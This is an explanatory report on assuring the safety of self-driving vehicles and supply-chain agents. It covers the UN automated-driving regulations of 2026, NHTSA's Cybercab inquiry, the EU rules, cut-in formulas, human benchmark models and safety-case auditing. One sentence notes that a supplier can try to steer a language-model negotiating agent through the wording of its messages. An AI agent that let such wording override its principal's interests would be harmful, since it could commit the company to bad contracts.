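# Safety assurance, explanation and audit for self-driving vehicles and supply-chain agents

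## What has to be assured, and who decides

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence that someone other than its builder can check. For road vehicles, this work long concerned hardware such as brakes, lamps, seat belts and the strength of the body. Human drivers supplied the judgement, and licensing law covered them separately. Self-driving software takes over that judgement, so the people who approve vehicles now have to assess driving as well. Companies that move goods have a related problem, because programs decide what they order, which van goes where and who works on Saturday, and no authority inspects those programs beforehand.

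### Automated driving and driver assistance

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this task as the full set of tactical and operational functions.

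Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, leaves a human in charge, who must supervise throughout even when there is little steering or braking to do. In a self-driving vehicle, the system watches the road instead, but a passenger often cannot tell the difference by looking. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes amendments to UN rules under which an assistance system may start motorway manoeuvres by itself, such as a lane change, without asking the driver to put hands on the wheel. The driver is still legally responsible for the car during these manoeuvres.

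Engineers usually draw the distinction using levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. At Level 3 the system drives and the human may look away, but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 it needs no human to take over within its design limits, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. An ADS begins at Level 3. Specialists can also get this boundary wrong. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm blog, classifies UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping as driver assistance, but a vehicle approved under that regulation is a Level 3 system because it drives itself in its lane until it signals the driver to take over.

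The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. One ADS might have an ODD of dry motorways below 130 km/h, and another the mapped streets of a single city, by day and night, without snow. When conditions fall outside the ODD, the system has to hand over to a human or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A safety claim holds only inside the ODD that its evidence covers, so a million safe miles in a desert city are weak support for a launch in Oslo.

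### Staged and end-to-end designs

Most methods for checking an ADS were developed for modular software, which works in stages. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the vehicle, prediction estimates where they will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Several of these stages may well use neural networks, but each passes on an output that a person can inspect, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds.

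An end-to-end system replaces these separately engineered stages with one trained model that turns sensor input into a driving plan. In an October 2026 paper for the UN group on automated driving, summarised by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan said such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. It also raised concerns that outsiders see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash.

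Both designs are learning systems wherever their behaviour comes from training on data. A developer may freeze the model at release or let it keep changing in use, and an approval given on one day means something different in each case.

### Agents in the supply chain

A supply-chain agent is software that makes or proposes, with some independence, decisions about ordering, stock, routing, purchasing or work allocation. The term covers programs that have little in common technically.

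A supermarket chain's forecasting and reordering program predicts next week's demand for each product in each shop, subtracts the stock in hand and on the way, and orders the rest from the supplier. If it makes a mistake, milk spoils or shelves are empty. In a hospital pharmacy, the same mistake could leave a ward without a drug. A route or shift allocator assigns parcels to vans and hours to workers. Its mistakes may leave workers with a round that nobody can finish within the legal driving time, or with fewer hours for reasons no manager can explain. A language-model agent that buys or negotiates reads suppliers' offers, writes replies and agrees a price. It can commit the company to a bad contract, and a supplier can try to influence it through the wording of a message.

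These harms all develop more slowly than a collision with a pedestrian, which can happen within half a second. Many are reversible, and a person can often check an agent's proposal before it takes effect. But a small bias in an ordering or rostering rule can repeat across thousands of decisions before anyone notices it. The law sets no ODD for such agents, though a careful company sets similar limits for itself, such as a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers, and a quantity above which a buyer must sign.

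### One hard stop, three kinds of record

Suppose an automated taxi travelling at 50 km/h on a clear road brakes hard to a stop, and the car behind runs into it. Nobody in either car saw any reason for the taxi to brake.

The log is the time-stamped record of what the system received, decided and did. It might show that the software registered a pedestrian ahead with moderate confidence, that the planner requested full braking two tenths of a second later, and that the brakes responded. If the road was actually clear, the log would not show why the software registered a pedestrian.

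An explanation is an account of why the system produced that decision, meant for a particular person. The passenger may only need to know that the car mistook a shadow under a bridge for someone stepping out. The engineer needs to know which feature of the camera image caused the mistake and whether other bridges will cause it too. Either account can sound plausible and still be wrong. For example, a separate program that watches the video might report that the taxi "slowed for a cyclist on the pavement", which fits the scene even if the cyclist had no effect on the decision. A faithful explanation reports the factors that actually produced the decision. An engineer can partly test for this by replaying the recorded input with the shadow removed and checking whether the car still brakes. The engineer can also find the false pedestrian in the object list of a modular system, but an end-to-end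 model may have no such list, which is an example of Japan's concern about root causes.

In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether processes, records and claims meet stated criteria. The auditor of the braking taxi might check whether the company had received earlier reports of the same fault, whether staff followed the written procedure for handling them, and whether the company's claimed rate of false braking matches the logs. An auditor can do all this without finding out what was wrong with the image. A company can also have perfect logs that no outsider has examined, or pass an audit of its procedures while its vehicles keep stopping under bridges.

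### Approval before sale, or a check afterwards

Vehicle laws use two main systems for deciding who judges such evidence. Under type approval, used in the EU and Japan, a manufacturer applies to a national authority for approval of a vehicle type before selling it. A technical service tests the vehicle and examines the documents, the authority issues a certificate, and the manufacturer must then build every vehicle to match the approved type.

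The United States uses self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets them, and NHTSA checks afterwards, as with Tesla's Cybercab.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla opened a commercial taxi service in Austin, Texas, using a two-seat vehicle with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and told NHTSA that it had certified the vehicle to every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), gives an estimated population of 1,000 vehicles. The inquiry mainly concerns the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on treating certain standards as inapplicable.

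A week later the agency turned the request into a legal demand. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that the Special Order of 10 September contained 21 requests, required sworn answers and carried penalties of up to $139 million. Federal law forbids a company to certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading, so the agency is examining Tesla's diligence as well as its car.

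Under the braking standard, the "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab lacks. Lambert infers from one of the requests that Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a vehicle that never has one. The argument has some merit, since a pedal protects nobody in a car without a driver. But NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to revise such standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, and the existing ones remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The agency would have less reason to rewrite the pedal rule if it believed the rule already did not apply to driverless cars. Tesla could also have sought an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox petitioned for one for its own vehicle without a steering wheel, and in July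 received approval for limited commercial deployment, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026).

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer and got until 30 October. It did answer, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found only one sentence in the public file: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Type approval would probably not have made the file public either, because approval authorities also protect manufacturers' documents. Under type approval, however, an official would have read the evidence before the first passenger got in.

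The inquiry is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because it concerns only whether the car has the equipment that the standards require. No federal standard sets how well an ADS must drive, so Tesla could win every point about pedals and mirrors without showing that the Cybercab drives safely. NHTSA can address driving behaviour separately, through its power over safety defects. On 9 October the agency opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner had sent links to three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) commits the agency only to deciding whether to grant or deny the petition.

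### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two texts that share core technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Both texts require an audited safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe), a data recorder and monitoring after launch.

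The regulations apply to vehicles whose ADS performs the entire driving task within a defined ODD, which means Level 3 and above. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 covers cars and buses (categories M1 to M3), vans and lorries (N1 to N3), and light four-wheelers (L6 and L7). Light four-wheelers are included for the future, since the motorcycle industry's association told the Forum that its members don't make automated ones yet. Global Technical Regulation 26 uses simpler categories, 1 for vehicles that carry people and 2 for vehicles that carry goods.

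The same session dealt with the problem holding up the Cybercab. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026), the committee of the 1958 agreement adopted 92 amendments to adapt older regulations to automated vehicles, including those without manual controls. Countries under that agreement are thus changing their equipment rules as a driving rule arrives, while the United States is still rewriting its equipment rules and has no driving rule.

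Regulation 185, adopted in June, is likely to enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* counts 62 parties, so at least 13 would have to object to block it. That is unlikely, because more than half of the 62 took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. A single country can still stay out by notifying its disagreement, or postpone applying the regulation by announcing that it will not do so from the start.

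Once Regulation 185 is in force, an approval granted in one participating country counts in the others. This works easily for a headlamp because any competent laboratory gets the same reading. But Regulation 185 relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, and two competent reviewers can disagree about an argument. The authority that grants the approval therefore judges on behalf of the other countries. Switzerland asked in January whether authorities that receive another country's approval would also have certain powers in the draft, and the United Kingdom answered that only the authority granting the approval has them.

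The legal effect in the United States is modest. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a domestic process for incorporating some or all of the text, and a party that concludes it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. The United States is not obliged to adopt the rules, introduce type approval or accept vehicles that other countries have approved. Global Technical Regulation 26 does not bind Tesla or any other manufacturer there unless NHTSA makes its own rule. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026, with comments due a year later, and the proposed chapters include safety management systems and safety cases. China has gone further and told the UN working party in January that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft,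 with more detailed provisions.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the two texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. The caution is sound because the rules set out what a manufacturer must demonstrate, and no ADS has yet been assessed under them.

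### The EU AI Act and the systems nobody approves

The EU's AI Act of 2024 affects self-driving cars mostly indirectly, through vehicle law. Article 2(2) deals with high-risk AI in products that fall under the laws listed in Annex I, Section B, which include the EU's type-approval law for motor vehicles and its general vehicle safety regulation. The 2024 text exempts those products from nearly all of the Act's own duties, but it keeps the classification rule, a review clause and a set of articles that amend the sectoral laws. Those amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components in vehicles. The manufacturer of an ADS therefore still has to convince the approval authority.

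The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has entered into force according to a headline carried with ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The exact list of surviving articles for a compliance file should come from the consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

Supply-chain agents have no approval regime of their own. No authority certifies a reordering program before a supermarket switches it on, and no regulator keeps a register of negotiating agents. An allocator that assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits can count as high-risk under the AI Act, and contract, competition, employment and data-protection law apply to what any of these agents does. But those laws mostly take effect after a decision has hurt someone who is able to complain. Until then, the company that deploys the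 agent decides whether it is good enough and has to choose its own criteria, though its customers, insurers or auditors may ask questions.

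## Setting the safety target and finding the hazards

A safety target is the level of safety a system must reach before anyone may use it. Engineers can always find another way for a car to hurt someone, so they need a target to tell when they have dealt with enough hazards. Three targets are common for automated driving. A vehicle can meet one and fail another, although people often quote them as if they meant the same thing.

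### Three targets that can disagree

Engineering standards usually use the phrase "free from unreasonable risk", which accepts that some risk will remain but doesn't specify how much. Under the 2022 text of the EU's type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

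The UN rules of June 2026 compare a self-driving vehicle with "at least a competent and careful human driver", meaning someone sober, awake and attentive. The comparison is with what that driver would have done in each situation.

The target "fewer injuries than human drivers overall" is a statistic about a whole fleet. It is easier to meet than it sounds because the human drivers in the comparison include those who are drunk, tired or texting.

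Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people over a certain distance, including four pedestrians who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. Over the same distance, a fleet of automated taxis injures 50 people, including eight pedestrians who stepped out this way. The taxis never drive drunk or jump a red light, but they pass parked vans too fast. They easily meet the target of fewer injuries overall, but they don't match the competent and careful driver, who slows down beside parked vans. It is open to argument whether their risk is unreasonable. Their overall risk is lower than that of manual driving, which favours them under the EU definition, but an authority could point to the word "situations" in the same definition. A company that knew about the eight pedestrians, and could have protected most of them by lowering a speed setting, would struggle to call the remaining risk reasonable.

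The disagreement can also go the other way. If a child runs into an unlit road too late for any human to stop, the competent and careful driver would have hit the child too. An infrared camera might have prevented the collision, and the EU rule tells manufacturers to take the state of the art into account when they set their criteria. A manufacturer therefore does well to set a target for the overall injury rate and a separate limit for each serious hazard that might not show up in the average.

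The EU rule's one number, given in a footnote, is an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A thousand taxis driving twelve hours a day would take a little over two years to accumulate ten million hours, so no test fleet will prove the rate directly before launch. Because the rate is per hour, its strictness per kilometre depends on speed. Ten million hours is 250 million kilometres at an average of 25 km/h but a billion at 100 km/h, so the rate is four times as strict per kilometre for a motorway lorry as for a city taxi.

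*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance written for the Commission's research centre, stresses that the number is only an example. A manufacturer may count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use another measure. It also chooses which human-driven services to compare itself with, and must justify that choice. If no data exist on a truly comparable service, it need not use data on a different one. This flexibility is sensible, because a parking robot and a night bus have little in common. But it lets the applicant choose both the measure and the comparison, so an assessor should examine those choices before looking at the results.

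### The cut-in rule of UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rule on automated lane keeping, turns a general duty into a test. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One situation the regulation covers is the cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead.

Paragraph 5.2.5.2, in the copy held by the legal database Lexploria, sets conditions for the rule to apply. The vehicle cutting in must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it reaches a reference point. It reaches that point when its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The automated vehicle must then avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed, satisfies

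TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed in metres per second.

The formula follows from basic mechanics. A car braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to lose a closing speed of v, and dividing that distance by v gives a time of v/2a. The rule assumes braking at 6 m/s², which is hard but achievable for a car in good condition on a dry road. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect.

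If an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h and a van moves in ahead of it at 60 km/h, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. Dividing by 12 gives 0.69 seconds, and adding 0.35 gives a threshold of 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres. If the van moves in further ahead than that, the automated car has to avoid it. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold rises to 1.74 seconds and the gap to 29 metres, more than three times as far.

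An engineer can test this rule on a track with a tape measure and a clock. For conditions the specific paragraphs do not cover, the regulation applies its general requirement that the system limit the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

### The simulated driver behind the phrase

The next step is to decide which crashes such a driver could have prevented. An annex to Regulation 157 offers two simulated drivers as guidance, covering cut-ins, cut-outs (where the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and braking by the vehicle ahead. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too.

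The first model uses fixed delays. It ignores another car that stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its lane. Once the car goes further, the model allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts, and it brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds. The second model uses fuzzy logic, which grades a threat between zero and one instead of applying a threshold. It predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first (up to 4 m/s²) and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

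Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with human drivers in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver avoided a crash by braking. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements from video, removed the driver's braking, and had each model control the car instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

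The fixed-delay model braked in 34 events, later than the human in 27 of them and half a second later at the median. It crashed in three events where the real drivers had not. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. It once braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly. A human driver reacts faster on seeing a swerve, but the model's delay is fixed. For example, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is 0.85 m from the lane marking. If it drifts across at 0.4 m/s, the model starts to brake just as the car reaches the marking. If it swerves across at 1 m/s, it is already nearly 0.7 m inside the next lane when the braking starts.

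If the simulated driver responds too slowly, an automated system is excused for crashes that ordinary people avoid. A simulated driver that is too cautious makes some crashes count as preventable when no human could have prevented them, which holds the system to a stricter standard than the words of the regulation. The study is small and covers only cut-ins. But two-thirds of its drivers were under 35 and none were chosen for their skill, so a truly competent and careful driver should have done better, which makes the three crashes harder to excuse. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the way engineers describe a scenario in numbers also affects the results, by an amount that varies with the type of scenario, the driver model and the pass criteria.

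### The carmakers' objection

The UN rules of 2026 apply the same human comparison to all driving, without a formula for each manoeuvre. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that sell cars in the United States, raised two objections to the draft Global Technical Regulation in a letter to NHTSA of 23 February 2026. It said the comparison with a competent and careful driver has no measurable baseline, because the text neither defines that driver nor explains how a company would show that its system is as good. It also called the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" absolute and unachievable, because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need room to stop. The Alliance supported adoption of the UN text but asked NHTSA to reframe such provisions around unreasonable risk in any American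 version.

Both points matter in the United States, where the law requires vehicle standards to be objective so that manufacturers can certify their own cars. A manufacturer could hardly certify a car against a standard of "careful" driving, as it can against one of 8.7 metres.

The UN answers the first objection in a guidance document that accompanies the regulations. The United Kingdom proposed the relevant passage in May, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a revised version. The passage treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, independent of any technology. The manufacturer explains how it interprets and applies the concept for its system, taking national differences into account. It may simulate a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, describe the behaviour it expects of a good driver and check the system against that, or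 combine the two. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another, and it tells manufacturers to select and interpret any data on human drivers with care.

The manufacturer writes the baseline and the approval authority judges it. This can work under type approval but helps little under self-certification, where no official has to read the argument first. The guidance is still a draft that may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the regulation will probably take effect first.

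The second objection is only partly right. The requirement concerns collisions that the system's driving causes, so a taxi hit by another car while waiting at a red light would not breach it. Under the draft, the system must also aim to reduce the severity "when a collision cannot be avoided", as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That clause would make no sense if every collision were a breach. But the Alliance is right about the system's own mistakes, because no developer can promise that a perception system will never miss anything. Regulation 157 avoided this problem by limiting its requirement to foreseeable and preventable collisions.

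The Alliance's remedy, "unreasonable risk", has the same defect as the text the Alliance criticises. It contains no number either, and the EU defined it by comparison with a manually driven vehicle, so someone still has to measure how well people drive.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Once a company has set a safety target, it looks for situations in which its system could miss that target. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead of an automated taxi travelling at 50 km/h on a city street. None of the three scenarios in Regulation 157 resembles this, and both of its simulated drivers react only to vehicles already in view. The EU rule for fully automated vehicles requires them to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists who are obstructed from view, but it does not specify a speed or distance.

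The cut-in calculation still works, with the pedestrian as the slower road user. Suppose the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 50 km/h. With a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the taxi needs 21 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. To stop within 12 metres, it must be travelling at no more than about 36 km/h when the pedestrian appears.

Engineers use three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to look for the causes of such a collision. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by a malfunctioning component. ISO 21448 covers hazards in a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence, including faults in the training data and in the model. The EU rule has only two categories, functional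 safety for malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards without a system fault. A missed detection falls under operational safety unless a malfunction, such as a failed camera, caused it.

**Component failure.** Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the vehicle is in the situation, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. Together, the ratings set an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Nobody in a driverless taxi can take over if it brakes late, so late braking near pedestrians rates near the top of the scale. If the taxi passes the van at 36 km/h and a processor fault delays the brake command by half a second, the taxi hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h. Familiar remedies include a watchdog timer that detects the missing command and a second controller that can brake by itself.

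This analysis alone would find no fault with the taxi that drove by at 50 km/h, because every part worked. The camera detected the pedestrian immediately, and the brakes carried out the software's commands.

**Insufficient performance.** ISO 21448 starts from conditions that expose a weakness in a system with no faults. Here the van blocks the view and the planner treats the hidden space as empty. Low sun or a dark coat could delay detection further. The earlier example, in which the taxi braked for a falsely detected pedestrian under the bridge, is the same kind of problem. Analysts try to identify unknown dangerous conditions, then remove them or make them rare enough. The company might cap the speed beside parked vehicles, mount a sensor with a view past them, or exclude streets with dense parking from the ODD.

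A team that used only ISO 21448 would miss the stuck processor, because the method assumes that the parts work. The team could also miss a weakness that its own tests share.

**Faults in the data or model.** Suppose the pedestrian is pushing a pram, which comes into view a metre ahead of the adult. The people who labelled the training images drew boxes round adults but not prams, so the detector reacts only when the adult appears. At walking pace, this delays detection by about 0.7 seconds, and the taxi that could have stopped from 36 km/h now hits the pram at about 33 km/h. If the same people labelled the test images, the detector still gets a perfect score, because prams are not labelled there either. In a data and label review of the kind that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for, reviewers can expose this fault by checking who is missing from the data, how the labellers handled partly hidden people,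 and whether the test images are independent of the training images.

Even with flawless data and a detector that recognises every pram, the taxi could still drive past the van at 50 km/h, or a faulty processor could lose the brake command.

The documents overlap, and a late detection can reasonably appear in two analyses. This does no harm as long as someone is responsible for each cause. It is more dangerous if the hardware team assumes the perception team has covered the pram, while the perception team relies on a test score.

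None of the analyses determines how close the pedestrian may be when stepping out. At 12 metres the taxi can safely drive at 36 km/h, but at 5 metres only at about 21 km/h, and beside a van's bumper no useful speed is safe. Careful human drivers slow down more near a school or an ice-cream van and accept a small risk elsewhere, rather than crawling past every parked van. The manufacturer has to turn that habit into a speed for each kind of street, and that speed depends on the safety target.

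## Writing the safety case and having it audited

After a manufacturer sets its safety targets and analyses the hazards, it must persuade someone else that the vehicle meets those targets. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft long before they wrote them for self-driving cars.

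### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the taxi can stop within 26 metres from 40 km/h". Evidence is a trustworthy record of a fact, such as a test result or an inspection report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what the safety case's writers know or assume to what they want to show.

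A safety case starts with a top claim, usually that the vehicle is acceptably safe within its ODD. The writers divide this claim into sub-claims, and divide those again, until each is small enough to support directly with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree, using a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation.

Wagner and Carlan (2024) call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. "The taxi passed every brake test, so it yields to pedestrians" is invalid even if every test result is genuine, because a taxi with good brakes can still fail to detect a pedestrian. "The taxi detects every pedestrian and stops for each one, so it yields to pedestrians" is valid but unsound, because no real detector catches every pedestrian.

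Every case also rests on unproven assumptions, such as that the city repaints worn crossings. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from the motor-industry body MISRA, sets out where such assumptions may be necessary. It notes that no single organisation is responsible for assuring that vehicles, roads and communications work together to avoid harm. If the city doesn't know that the taxi company relies on it to repaint crossings, the assumption may fail without either of them noticing.

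A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Older safety cases often left out such doubts or mentioned them only in the minutes of review meetings. Newer methods include them in the argument tree, next to the part they challenge.

### One branch in full

An example claim is "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings within its ODD". The figures below are illustrative and assume an automated taxi with staged software that drives at up to 40 km/h on mapped city streets.

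The claim is too vague to test, so the authors first make it more specific. The taxi must yield to any pedestrian who is on a crossing or about to step onto it, and it may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 such encounters. With a half-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the taxi needs about 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The authors then divide the task into four sub-claims and allow each a share of the failures.

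| Sub-claim | Failures allowed per 10,000 encounters | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi knows that the crossing is there | 1 | 30,000 passes over surveyed crossings, none missed | The city may have painted a new crossing since the survey |
| It detects the pedestrian at least 26 m before the crossing | 2 | 15,000 encounters, no late detection | A parked van may hide the pedestrian until the taxi is closer |
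| It recognises that the pedestrian is about to cross | 5 | 6,000 recorded encounters, no error according to human reviewers | The reviewers may misjudge what the pedestrian intended |
| It then stops in time | 1 | 30,000 simulated stops, checked against track tests | The real road may be more slippery than the simulated one |

The taxi can fail to yield only if at least one of the four sub-claims fails. Its failure rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of the four allowances, which is 9 in 10,000, just inside the limit. This holds even if the failures are linked, as when heavy rain both hides the pedestrian and lengthens the stop. The amounts of evidence are the minimum for these allowances, because a run of n independent encounters without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An assessor could object that four statements at 95% confidence guarantee only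 80% confidence in all of them together, and ask for more encounters.

The company can answer the doubt about the parked van by capping the taxi's speed beside parked vehicles and rewriting the second sub-claim to match.

The branch is weakest at the third sub-claim. Suppose two people reviewed each recording and disagreed in 120 of the 6,000 about whether the pedestrian meant to cross. That is 2% of the encounters, forty times the error rate the sub-claim allows, so the reviewers' judgement is too imprecise to support it. More recordings wouldn't help, because the reviewers would still disagree at the same rate.

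A better repair is to remove the need to judge intention. The taxi could stop for anyone standing within a metre of the kerb at a crossing, and engineers can measure where a person is standing far more reliably than what the person intends. The taxi would then sometimes stop for people who are only waiting for a friend, and a driver behind might run into it. Whoever writes the safety case would have to add that doubt to the branch and answer it too.

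### What UL 4600 and Regulation 185 require

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes it as requiring a claim-based safety case that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. The standard contains long lists of topics that developers must address or explain why they have left out. If they exclude snow from the ODD, for example, they still have to explain how the vehicle will recognise snow and what it will do when snow starts falling. The standard sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no technology.

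UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that would show if a claim is false. For the crossing branch, one indicator might be how often pedestrians step back as the taxi approaches. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case, but the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

To get approval under UN Regulation 185, a manufacturer must have a safety case and a safety management system (SMS). The SMS consists of the manufacturer's processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk. According to UN News (2026), it must cover the full life cycle of the automated driving system and be audited.

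The draft of Global Technical Regulation 26 gives more detail on the shared requirements. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's letter to NHTSA, the draft required the safety case to contain a description of the system, a safety concept and an argument made of claims and evidence. It also required the safety management system (SMS) to include risk management and control over suppliers.

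The SMS also keeps the safety case up to date. If the company changes the pedestrian detector in March, the 15,000 encounters recorded in January were with the old detector. Someone has to notice this, reopen that branch of the safety case and decide which evidence still applies.

### Auditing the company and assessing the case

Suppose passengers have complained that the taxi cut in front of people at crossings. An SMS auditor would pick a few complaints and trace who received them, how soon an engineer watched the recording, and whether anyone had the authority to stop the fleet. An assessor of the safety case would check whether the claim about yielding is still supported in light of the complaints, and how the reviewers had judged the 6,000 recordings. The company might do well in the audit because its staff handled every complaint promptly, but still have weak evidence for its safety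 case.

According to the law firm Sidley, the draft required periodic independent audits of the SMS, both internal and external, and let authorities ask for demonstrations or additional testing. Each country could also choose whether to run its own confirmatory tests.

It is less clear who may do this work. Under type approval, the approval authority is responsible and usually relies on a technical service. The draft also required an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance noted that it did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are sufficiently separate from the development team. It also found no clear qualifications for SMS auditors, no audit frequency, and no rule on whether one jurisdiction must accept an audit from another. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), mutual recognition of SMS audits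 is on the UN working group's list for its next phase, so it remains unsettled.

The guidance that will accompany the two regulations could also make the audits shallower. One proposal from July 2026 would delete the expectation that a company actively develops its staff's competence through structured training, and refer instead to the existence and maintenance of training plans. Another would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of communication channels. It is much easier for an auditor to check that a plan exists than that it works, and two auditors are more likely to agree on whether it exists. But a company can have a training plan and still have staff who don't know what to do with a complaint about a crossing.

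The regulation's assessment rules also don't fully match its requirements. On 30 September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper comparing the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 with the assessment provisions in section 8. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper identifies requirements with no specific assessment provision, assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, and passages that do not correspond directly. A manufacturer might therefore have to meet a requirement that nobody checks, or an assessor might ask for something that the manufacturer has no clear duty to provide. The paper lists options for section 8, which are to keep it as it is, align it, simplify it, remove it or merge it into other sections. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, and authorities will probably have to judge the first applications under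 the present text.

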